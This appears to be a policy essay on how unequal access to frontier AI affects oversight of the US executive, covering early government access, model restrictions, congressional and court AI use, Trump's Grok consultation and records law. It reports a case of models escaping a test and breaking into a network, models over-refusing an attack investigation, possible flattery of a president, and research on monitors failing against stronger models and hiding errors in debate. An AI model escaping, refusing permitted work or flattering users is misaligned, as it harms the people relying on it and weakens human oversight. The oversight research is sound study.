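The NSA's month of testing looks for hacking skills, and the order provides for limits on how the government may use the model, so the testing does not by itself give the president better political advice. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 5, may matter more. The Congressional Research Service quotes its instruction to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals". A White House aide who used such a model every day for foreign policy could easily ask it how the Senate would react to a treaty, though no public evidence shows that anyone has done so.

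The agencies finished their plan for voluntary access, called the framework, by the August 1 deadline. But the White House would not reveal what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September the large AI companies had read it, while the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

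Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes testing the framework by asking whether a member of Congress could say what makes a model "covered". Members who have not had a private briefing could not say this, or how much of the 30 days the government uses, or whether the limits on use rule out political advice. Congress therefore cannot measure this part of the gap, even though it could pass a law to change it.

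Companies may also find it hard to stay out of the framework. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns that those that do could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) goes further and calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. That judgment would be harder to defend from the order's text alone, but ten days after signing it, the administration showed that it had other ways to act.

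### The June restrictions

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order, issued under export control powers, covered foreign nationals working in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

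Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic had released it to the public only days before. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government of a possible way around those safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Anthropic and the government then negotiated in private for eighteen days. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for trusted partners on June 26, and the government lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30.

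These restrictions did not obviously widen the advisory gap, because Anthropic also switched the models off for government users, except perhaps at any agency with a separate arrangement. The limits on OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 look more like exclusive access. According to PYMNTS, the administration pressed OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of partners it had approved. While this lasted, the executive had a say in who could use one of the best models in the world and could have excluded any overseer.

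Control of the gap is therefore shared. AI companies choose when to release a model and to whom, but the executive can quickly override them. Congress can limit that power by law, but during those eighteen days it could only ask questions.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 18 to ask what analysis officials had done beforehand and whether other companies should expect the same. On August 3, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly were still asking, in a letter, what rules applied (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns, but objected to an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" and reminded the administration that Congress had delegated the export control powers.

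The senators asked nine questions and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. They wanted to know the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority, the officials responsible and how a company could appeal. In the seventh question, they asked about changes that officials tell a company to make to a model, perhaps informally and under threat of export controls, and how the government records such demands. This question bears most directly on the quality of other people's advice, because an executive who can demand such changes may be able to influence what everyone else's model will answer.

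The senators were mainly worried that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could suddenly become unavailable. None of their nine questions was about Congress's own access. Their letter also came more than a month after the restrictions ended. Oversight often comes late like this because the executive can act first.

### What a head start is worth

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published figures that allow a rough estimate of what such delays cost. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If the trend holds, a head start of *t* months lets the leading side's model do tasks longer by a factor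 of

2^(*t*/3.6)

A model that is 30 days newer can manage tasks about 1.2 times as long, one that is six months newer 3.2 times as long, and one that is a year newer 10 times as long. METR found that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so a model a year older would manage tasks of less than three hours.

The contest formula can convert these factors into chances of winning if we assume, generously, that advice improves in proportion to task length. The last two columns below assume that the sides are otherwise equal.

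| Head start | Task length, newer model ÷ older | Older model's limit if the newer one manages 27 hours | Newer side wins if *r* = 0.3 | Newer side wins if *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 1.1 | 24 hours | 51% | 53% |
| 30 days | 1.2 | 22 hours | 51% | 55% |
| 2 months | 1.5 | 18 hours | 53% | 60% |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours | 59% | 76% |
| 1 year | 10 | 2.7 hours | 67% | 91% |

In this table, a lead of thirty days hardly matters, though a lead of a year could matter a great deal. But the table treats progress as smooth, and models improve in jumps. Suppose a company releases a new model every three months and the government always gets it a month early. For one month in three, the government's model can do tasks 1.8 times as long as anyone else's can, and for the other two months it has no lead. The factor of 1.2 is the average over the whole period. A president who knew the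 release schedule could time a difficult fight for the month when the government has the lead.

METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and Davidson expected AI to master strategy later than coding. METR found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has published a doubling time for political advice. If advice is improving more slowly than software skills, the table overstates the effect of a delay. The table could also understate it if the newest model passes some threshold, such as giving advice reliable enough for a leader to follow without much checking.

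Mythos is one real case. The NSA reportedly began using it in April 2026, and the public first got Fable 5 in June. That lead of about two months is longer than the order allows for but still near the top of the table.

### How Congress met Mythos

Members of Congress saw Mythos before the public did, but they watched others use it rather than using it themselves. In April, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the staff of the House Homeland Security Committee separate classified briefings on their new hacking-capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. In May, Anthropic's executives demonstrated Mythos live to the committee's members. An aide told Government Executive that this was one of the first live demonstrations to Congress (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026).

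Mark Warner and Tom Cotton, who lead the Senate Intelligence Committee, heard about Mythos from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. They were relying on an agency their committee oversees to describe a tool the agency already had. A committee can learn from a briefing what a model can do, but the members could not ask the model their own questions, such as which parts of the agency's budget request looked weakest.

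The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the executive-branch agency that defends civilian government networks, also reportedly lacked full access to Mythos. A legislator who was briefed in May may therefore have seen more of the model than some of the officials who most needed it.

The executive branch has occasionally left itself with less access to AI than its overseers. For several weeks during the Anthropic dispute, House aides could use Claude for official work while federal agencies were under the president's orders to stop using it.

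### Chatbots on Capitol Hill

The Senate's own rules have probably limited its staff's use of AI more than any 30-day window has. In 2023 the Senate let staff try a few chatbots, but only for research and with non-sensitive data. It first approved chatbots for use with official Senate data in March 2026, when it cleared Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* reproduces the announcement, which recommends Copilot for "routine Senate work" such as editing documents and preparing talking points.

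It would be wrong to put the three-year delay into the formula, even though three years is very long by METR's measure. The Senate approved products, and OpenAI and Google keep changing the models inside them, so a Senate aide using ChatGPT today is not using the 2023 model.

The aide mostly lacks an *agent*, an AI system that can carry out a long task by itself with files, software and a web browser. In September, McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices had chatbots but were not authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI safety. METR's 27-hour figure applies to models that can work as agents. A person who can only type questions into a chat window has to break the work into small pieces and loses much of what the model can do. An agent could read four years of a ministry's ledgers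 overnight and list every payment just under the reporting limit, while a chatbot would need somebody to paste the ledgers in.

The Senate's sergeant at arms, who runs its security and much of its technology, has moved carefully. Hemingway (2026), in *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*, told a subcommittee in April that her office was reviewing more than 40 other AI tools. It planned to look at agents in the fiscal year that began in October, and she gave booking plane tickets as an example of what they might do. She asked for $2.8 million more for AI licences, which is little enough in the federal budget that money is not the main obstacle.

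The House has been bolder. It bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI* (2026) reports that it has also conditionally approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff for *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer. One person familiar with House operations said the House is hurrying because if it falls behind the executive branch, "we're not performing effective oversight".

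Only about half of those 6,000 licences are in use. Aubrey Wilson, who trains congressional offices for the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, was interviewed in Tews (2026), *Can Congress Use AI?* She said that many staffers had still never logged on to ChatGPT or written a prompt, and that both chambers had approved tools without providing much training. If American staff respond to training as Pakistan's judges did, training would help many offices more than a newer model would.

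Those who use AI mostly use it for office work, such as looking up local reporters, putting complex policies into plain language and inventing acronyms for bills. Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about Medicare. The Post found a few uses closer to strategic advice. One House subcommittee had AI suggest witnesses for a hearing and help draft questions, which requires anticipating how a witness will try to avoid them. One aide gave a personal Claude account years of his text messages with journalists to ask which of them had taken his ideas before.

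This last example also suggests that Congress has more access to AI than official approvals indicate. Most of the staff the Post interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody it asked could name a case of either chamber punishing someone for breaking them. A former senior Republican aide described his office's use of AI as a "free-for-all". The gap between an ambitious House aide and a White House aide may be quite small, at least for work that uses only public information. It is probably larger in offices whose members have banned AI altogether. State legislators' access can vary in the same way. Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator with no full-time staff, uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing bills.

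The opposition party may face fewer restrictions on AI use than anyone else. Its campaign staff work outside Congress's computer systems and can buy any AI product on the market, including agents.

A precise comparison with the executive branch is impossible for now. Federal agencies publish much of what governs their use of AI, but neither chamber of Congress publishes a list of approved tools or the standards for approving them. Wilson told FedScoop that this makes the comparison very hard.

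### Questions the model refuses

The Copilot that the House bought will not criticise a politician, a party or a political group. When one staffer asked, it replied that it "can't create content that criticizes or condemns" them. Criticising the executive is a large part of what overseers do, so this restriction makes the tool less useful to them, though it might have seemed a sensible precaution for an office product that Republicans and Democrats share.

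The limit may be easy to get around. Copilot might decline to attack the president's budget but still answer a neutral question about which of the budget's forecasts looks least likely. House staff can also switch to Claude or ChatGPT. The bigger problem is that a refusal that applies to everyone can favour one side. A president's staff rarely need a model to condemn the president. They need plans, timetables and legal arguments, which a rule against political criticism doesn't restrict.

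Safety rules can have the same lopsided effect. The five senators mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into a company's network. American models refused so many of the company's requests that it could not rely on them to investigate the attack, so it used a Chinese model. A committee investigating a government hacking programme could run into the same refusals, while the agency that ran the programme might have negotiated for fewer of them, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did for Claude. No congressional committee is known to have done the same.

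### Data and inference compute

Congress has barely connected AI to its own files, let alone the government's. Copilot cannot search a Senate office's drives or email and can use only what a user gives it. House rules forbid staff to give a chatbot sensitive information, including personal information about constituents. These protections are reasonable, but they leave a model with little information about the member it advises.

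The executive holds far more data than Congress, but it is unclear how much of it any model can use. Nobody has shown that the White House has built anything like DiNapoli's hub. This data advantage is mostly potential for now, though Congress could not match it by buying better software.

The gap may be widest in secret work. Congressional aides who handle classified information must follow strict protocols, and The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reported that nobody on the Senate Intelligence Committee would describe its rules for AI. The Democrats' spokesperson declined on security grounds. NSPM-11 pushes the agencies that this committee oversees to adopt the best models available. If cleared aides cannot use comparable tools on classified files, the committee most entitled to see the executive's secrets may have little AI help in reading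 them.

There is less public evidence about inference compute than about the other five parts of the gap. FedScoop reports that several AI developers offer federal agencies a year's access for $1 or less, and that it was unclear whether Congress gets the same terms. Those offers concern the price of a licence, not how much computing power is used for each answer. The White House could pay for hundreds of attempts at an important question and keep the best one, but so could a committee with a few thousand dollars and permission to spend it. Unless a company rations its best model, this should be among the easier parts of the gap to close.

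Hemingway also plans to evaluate models that run on the Senate's own machines and has asked for a data scientist to lead the work. These would be safer for confidential files, and no one could cut them off overnight by giving an order to a supplier. But companies seldom let customers hold the weights of their best models, so the Senate would probably have to use an openly released model that is some months behind. At six months, the table's factor of 3.2 would apply. The Senate could also keep using a supplier's stronger model, with the weaker one for confidential files and as a backup.

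### Other governments

One of the AI tools that the British government announced for civil servants in January 2025 is clearly meant for strategic advice. The tool, Parlex, searches years of parliamentary debates to help predict how members of parliament (MPs) will react to a policy. An official drafting a bill can use it to find out which MPs are likely to object, and on what grounds, before they have seen the bill.

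Parlex works from public speeches, so an opposition party could build its own version from the same record and use it to find government MPs who might rebel. The government would still know which policy it is about to announce, and its whips, the MPs who manage votes, would still hear in private what their colleagues would never say in a debate. Parlex probably adds less to the government's power than the whips do.

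Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of the executive like the NSA, also sees some frontier models early. Levi and colleagues describe how leading developers, also voluntarily, give it models for safety testing before release. When Anthropic disabled its models in June, however, British ministers and the opposition lost access at the same time. For most countries, the most important decisions about access to frontier models are made in Washington and San Francisco.

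In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026, and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. The Federal National Council is the closest thing the cabinet has to an overseer, but giving it the same AI would hardly constrain the cabinet. The council can recommend changes to a bill but cannot block it, and the rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of its 40 members and choose who may vote for the other half.

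Parliaments have also built tools, mainly for office work. Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented three in 2025, which help staff research legislation, help deputies draft amendments and answer citizens' questions about the chamber's work. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has used Ulysses for years to sort documents and citizens' comments. None of these tools is equivalent to Parlex, because none forecasts what the government will do next. A parliament could start building one that does from much the same kind of data, since ministers speak in public as often as MPs do.

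### Judges

Judges have less use for strategic advice than legislators do, but they need help with long records. The American federal judiciary issued interim guidance in July 2025 that lets courts use AI and warns judges against delegating the core work of deciding cases. Details are harder to find for the judiciary than for most federal agencies, as FedScoop also noted. In England and Wales, judges have Copilot Chat on their official devices.

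Early experience has made courts cautious. In October 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee that their staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity to help draft court orders that contained serious errors. Both judges had withdrawn the orders and tightened their rules. Courts have more to lose from such errors than legislators, who can correct a bad speech the next day. The executive obeys a court because of its authority, and citing a case that doesn't exist damages that authority.

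Courts also depend less on their own AI, because each side brings its best arguments to the judge. If the people suing to stop the canal have a frontier model, the judge benefits from it even without using AI. The greater danger is a lawsuit in which the government has excellent AI and a small environmental group has almost none. The government's brief would then anticipate every objection, while the group would miss the words "of similar purpose" in the flood-control act. American judges are allowed to look for the missing argument themselves but have little time, though a clerk with a good model could search the act in minutes.

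## Whether overseers can see and test the advice

To check the AI advice behind a decision, an overseer has to obtain it and then judge it, perhaps with a weaker model than the executive used. In the most public case so far, two members of Congress tried to find out what President Trump had asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

### What Trump asked Grok

*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes an account TIME published on October 1, 2026, of an undisclosed meeting in December 2025, when Musk visited the Oval Office and Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. Trump, who was then ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he said were smuggling drugs, asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and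 deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro the next month, people celebrated in the streets, and Trump reportedly came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

Grok's forecast was strategic advice, but it may not have mattered. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that there is no evidence that Grok determined the operation. Trump also had little need of a chatbot to learn that Maduro was unpopular.

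On October 28, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump to object that he had consulted Grok but not Congress before using force (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). They also warned that chatbots make serious mistakes. Earlier in 2026, the military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials then discovered that the report relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. Raskin and Garcia added that unsecured chatbots could leak military plans and that chatbots' owners can shape their answers. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler after Musk had it adjusted to be less "politically correct".

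The last of these worries resembles a secret loyalty, but the letter's evidence for it in this case is weak. The letter cites Musk's business interests in China, but China was one of Maduro's closest allies, so an owner anxious to please it would hardly have wanted Grok to encourage his capture. Flattery is a more likely problem, since a president who was already attacking Venezuelan boats got an answer he probably liked. To tell whether Grok was flattering him, an overseer would need to see the exact wording of his question.

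Raskin and Garcia asked Trump to preserve his and his staff's exchanges with Grok and other chatbots. They also asked for a closed-door briefing by November 11. The briefing was to cover the rules for keeping prompts and answers, contracts with AI companies, security, access to the data and any past incidents, according to Wilkinson's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026). The request in the House Oversight Democrats' announcement, *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump’s* (2026), is for the White House to keep the conversations, not to hand them over.

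No reply appears to have become public, though there could have been an unannounced closed-door briefing. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law. That offered limited reassurance because the administration was arguing in court that the main law on presidential records was unconstitutional.

As members of the minority, the two Democrats could not force an answer. Just before the midterm elections, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) said they would be in line to chair their committees if their party won the House. ABC News' *Democrats take the House* (2026) reports that it won, and NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) says the new majority will be able to subpoena records and compel testimony. The committees will have far greater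 legal power in January than they had in October, though their AI will be much the same.

Congress learned of the conversation ten months late, and only because someone in the room talked to a reporter. AI logs played no part in the disclosure, though they may be a great help to auditors. If Trump had used Grok alone, perhaps nobody outside the company would have known.

In March 2025, the magazine *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Nobody can use such a request to obtain an American president's exchanges, because the US Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president or the president's closest staff.

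### Who owns a president's prompts

The Presidential Records Act applies instead. Congress passed it in 1978, after President Nixon had tried to destroy some records of what he did in office. American Oversight's *Trump and the Presidential Records Act* (2026) explains that the act makes the records of a president and the president's staff public property. It covers whatever they create or receive as part of their official duties. A president creates a prompt and receives the answer, so Raskin and Garcia have a good argument that both are presidential records.

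Some strategic advice would fall outside the act, which treats material about elections as personal if it has no bearing on official duties. A president could therefore ask a model how to win the midterms and lawfully delete the exchange. There may also be practical gaps, since the only copy of a conversation could be on the company's servers if Trump used Musk's phone or account.

Even complete records would be slow to help a committee, because the act opens them to the public only five years after a president leaves office. A president may also seal some categories for up to 12 years, including advisers' confidential advice. Whether a chatbot counts as an adviser is untested.

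On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the whole act unconstitutional. In a 52-page opinion, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump White House to Preserve Records Despite DOJ Opinion*, the office argued that Congress was regulating the presidency in a way "untethered from any valid and identifiable legislative purpose". It concluded that Trump no longer had to comply. No earlier administration had challenged the act in this way, and Trump's first administration had followed it.

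The next day, White House Counsel David Warrington sent staff new rules that required them to keep text messages only if the texts were the sole record of official decision-making, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's assault on public records* (2026). Warrington wrote that the presidency had existed for 200 years without Congress intruding on the executive's rights in this way, Good Morning America reported. A White House spokesperson said the policy would preserve important records, but the White House decides which records are important. Schiff (2026) and other Democratic senators warned the White House that destroying records would seriously harm congressional oversight.

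American Oversight and the American Historical Association sued in April. In May, a federal judge in Washington ordered the White House Office, the National Security Council, DOGE and all of the president's advisers to comply fully with the act. Anyone who texts about official business must copy the messages to an official account. American Oversight's summary of the order does not list the president among those bound by it. The advisers who sat with Trump during the Grok session would have to keep what they wrote, but it is less clear that anyone could make Trump do the same.

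The government appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that on October 16 the judges "hounded" the government's lawyer as they looked for any limit on a president's authority over his work documents. They had apparently not ruled by early December. NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) says the case could reach the Supreme Court.

According to the American Historical Association, the challengers rely on a 1977 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a law giving the government custody of Nixon's papers. That law applied only to Nixon, so the administration has some room to argue that a permanent rule is different. Congress also had a stronger reason to act against Nixon than a general wish for transparency, and the Court might reasonably ask whether every later president has given Congress such a reason.

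Federal agencies keep their records under a separate law. Wilkinson summarises guidance from the National Archives that agencies should keep AI exchanges as records if they rely on them for decisions or official business, or put the results into an agency system. Each agency decides when an employee's use of AI is more than a convenience and creates a record. An official could also argue that rejected advice need not be kept because nobody relied on it. But if the works ministry had received AI advice that its canal transfers were illegal and had gone ahead anyway, a court would want to see that advice most of all.

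The funding conditions that DiNapoli suggests for a presidential AI model could include a requirement to keep its prompts, outputs and logs. This would work for a system that needs public money, but it wouldn't cover a chatbot that a president borrows from a friend without using public funds.

### Executive privilege

Even if the White House keeps a record of an exchange, it may refuse to release that record. Executive privilege lets a president withhold some confidential communications from Congress and the courts. The Supreme Court recognised this privilege in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), reasoning that advisers who expect their remarks to become public will be less candid. The same ruling still made Nixon surrender his tapes for a criminal trial.

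This reason doesn't fit AI well. A chatbot has no career to protect, so there is little need to shield its answers to keep it candid. The case for protecting the president's questions is stronger. A president who expected to see them in a newspaper might not ask a model to attack a favourite plan, or might not admit to misunderstanding a treaty. Since an answer usually reveals the question, a court might protect both. DiNapoli observes that a president's deliberations with AI raise issues of privilege but doesn't try to settle them, and no court appears to have settled them either.

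The claim of privilege over Trump's conversation with Grok would be weak, because Grok is a private company's chatbot and the company's owner, who had left the government, was in the room. The claim would be much stronger for a conversation with a purpose-built model inside the White House. The canal ministry would have less protection than the president, because in 2004 the appeals court in Washington limited the strongest form of the privilege to the president's own office.

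Delay may matter more than the final ruling in a privilege dispute. In 2012, President Obama claimed privilege over documents about Fast and Furious, a failed operation against gun traffickers, and the House sued. The two sides settled in 2019, two years after Obama left office. But a later president may not support a predecessor's claim. In 2022, a House committee obtained Trump's records about the attack on the Capitol after President Biden declined to assert privilege and the Supreme Court refused to block their release. Preserving AI exchanges may therefore help later overseers more than current ones.

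### When checking is easier than planning

If a committee obtains a plan, its model may be able to check the plan even if it could not have written it. Many problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. For example, a person may have to try dozens of possibilities to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

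Parts of a political plan are easier to check than to find. The president's model may have read thousands of pages of old statutes to find the flood-control act, but a clerk can read the act's phrase "of similar purpose" in a minute and see that it may not cover a canal. Ledger entries and quotations are similarly easy to check. A weaker model can check such things almost as well as a stronger one if it has the documents.

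As with the canal accounts, a weak model's failure to find a flaw still proves little. Checking that a plan is good is even harder, because the president's plan must work against whatever the legislature does, and then against whatever it does next. If there are five reasonable moves at each of six turns, there are 5^6 = 15,625 possible sequences of events. Similarly, a chess player can easily tell that a grandmaster's move is legal, but working out whether it is the best one takes nearly as much skill as finding it.

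Overseers seldom need to prove that a plan is good. A court decides whether the plan is lawful, which is closer to checking it against a statute than to judging its merits. A committee that wants to defeat the plan needs only one effective countermove, but it must judge how the president would respond, so a stronger AI model would help it.

Forecasts are also hard to test, because nobody can check them until the event happens, and one success proves little. Suppose Trump had thought Grok was equally likely to be a good forecaster, right 90 percent of the time, or a mediocre one, right 60 percent of the time. After one correct forecast, the chance that it was good would rise only from 50 to 60 percent. He would need to see eight correct forecasts in a row to be more than 95 percent sure. And a mediocre forecaster would also have predicted that some people would celebrate Maduro's fall, so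 that success should have raised his confidence in Grok even less.

### Learning from people with opposed interests

Overseers also learn from people who want to influence them. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when a decision-maker can learn the truth from such people. They assumed that an interested party can withhold facts but cannot lie, because others can verify whatever it discloses.

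A sceptical decision-maker may not need a rival source. Suppose the flood-control act covers three of the four canal transfers, and the ministry can prove this for each of the three. If the committee treats every transfer without proof as unlawful, the ministry will prove all three, since leaving one out would only hurt it. The committee can then infer that the act doesn't cover the fourth. To do this, the committee must know what the ministry wants and which facts it ought to have, and must be willing to treat the ministry's silence as evidence against it.

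A naive committee would do worse, because the ministry could mention one lawful transfer, say nothing about the others, and let the committee assume they were similar. Competition between witnesses does not always solve this. If the only other witness is the contractor, who also wants the canal, neither will mention the fourth transfer.

Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition does work if the informed parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose the full facts would justify releasing $1 billion. The ministry wants as much as possible, and an environmental group that knows the same facts wants as little as possible. The group gains by producing the facts if the committee is about to release too much, and the ministry gains by producing them if the committee is about to release too little. One of them therefore always has a reason to correct a mistake, so even a naive committee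 ends up releasing $1 billion.

This result is encouraging for overseers with weak AI, because the committee itself doesn't have to be clever. But the environmental group must know what the ministry knows, and in most disputes with an executive, the other side doesn't have that knowledge. The theorem also covers only facts that somebody can prove, and nobody can prove that the Senate will give in by Friday. Courts come closest to meeting these conditions, because the two sides usually want opposite results, each can demand documents from the other, and witnesses who lie risk prison.

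The sceptical rule is harder to apply to a president. Raskin and Garcia could treat the lack of a public reply as a sign that the conversations were embarrassing. But presidents of both parties also withhold harmless documents to protect the privilege for their successors. If a White House would have refused in any case, its silence is very weak evidence of embarrassing content.

### Weaker judges and stronger advisers

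Researchers have tested a similar idea by having AI models argue opposite sides before a less capable or less informed judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). One debater predicts how events will go, and the other challenges the weakest point at each turn. In the canal example, the judge would have to assess only the single sequence on which they finally disagree, instead of all 15,625.

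In the best-known experiments, judges answer questions about a story that the debaters can read but the judges cannot. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models. Both compared debate with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct one of two answers.

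| Study and judge | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human judges | not reported | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | about 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, weaker AI judges | 48% | about 54% | 76% |

When Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. Persuasive skill apparently helps the honest side more when a rival can expose a false claim. However, the judges had important help from software that marked which quotations really came from the story. This gave them verifiable facts of the kind that Milgrom and Roberts assumed. A committee without access to the ministry's files would have no such way to check quotations.

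The judges in these studies lacked information more than ability. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the single adviser was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. But debate was clearly better than having the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read something the judge could not. Results on the other tasks were mixed. Debate may therefore be better at giving judges information than at making up for a lack of skill.

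People's politics also affect how they judge arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about Covid-19. Debate improved accuracy by 10 percent compared with a single adviser. The gain was about 15 percent for people with mainstream views and about 5 percent for sceptics. In a divided committee, debate would probably also help least the members who most need correcting.

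All these debates were between advisers of roughly equal strength. The judge can be weaker than the executive's model, but someone on the other side needs a model about as good. It may therefore be enough to give comparable AI to an opposition party or a plaintiff and let courts, other legislators and voters judge the arguments, which is far easier than giving every overseer equal AI.

If nobody has comparable AI, the odds get much worse. Joshua Engels and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The stronger player's expected score is

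1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where *D* is the difference in ratings. A gap of 400 gives the stronger side 91 percent. This is the contest formula again, with *r* equal to 1 and one side ten times as good as the other. Engels and colleagues ran four kinds of contest between models and estimated how often oversight would succeed when the general gap was 400 points, even if the overseers could use models of intermediate strength as a chain of supervisors.

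| Contest | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding hidden traitors | 13.5% |
| Finding a back door in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The war game most resembles political strategy and has the worst result. But 400 points is a very large gap. The best models on the public leaderboard that rates chatbots on this scale took well over two years to gain that much, so the government's 30 days of early access would amount to a small fraction of that gap. Engels and colleagues also found that skill at a task can level off. For example, once both sides check quotations perfectly, a more capable model has no advantage. Overseers with weaker AI should therefore steer disputes towards records and statutes, where they are closest to that limit, and away from predictions.

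Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a weakness of debate in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that the honest one knows the conclusion is wrong but cannot find the mistake. A cost estimate for the canal with 2,000 assumptions could hide a mistake this way. Later research has proposed rules that avoid the problem under certain conditions, such as when a tiny error in one step wouldn't change the conclusion. Political forecasts often depend on small things, such as how one senator votes, so they may not meet this condition.

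### Whether a gap can be too large for legitimate authority

Rost argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that if the gap grows large enough, no method of checking will be adequate. He imagines a superintelligent system with legal authority over one limited area, such as verifying a treaty. Human institutions can suspend the system, and it tries to do its job. He finds that this arrangement fails four of his six conditions for acceptable government.

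He thinks better design might fix two of the failures: the system's powers would tend to expand, and everything would depend on one system. The other two would need new political theory. Citizens could not judge the reasons for a decision if no human mind could follow them. They also could not be free from domination, meaning another's uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, if the system could get around any check.

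The argument depends on a distinction between reasoning that is hidden and reasoning that people couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. A 200-page judgment is hard to read, but a patient reader can get through it. Rost says that if a superintelligent system's reasoning is only hidden, better tools could solve the problem, which would substantially change his conclusion.

Rost considers the objection that he has built the result into his premises, since he defines the system as far beyond human understanding and then requires people to understand it. He replies that his test gives varied results for existing institutions. Central banks mostly pass on accountability, and algorithms that advise on criminal sentences partly fail on legitimacy. This shows that the test can distinguish between institutions, but it doesn't answer the objection about superintelligence. He also calls a gap "radical"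 when it is large enough to stop the usual checks from working, so a radical gap defeats them almost by definition. Experiments like those above are needed to find out how large a gap has to be before that happens. Those experiments tested weaker judges with several rival AI systems, an arrangement that Rost admits could change his analysis but leaves for others to study.

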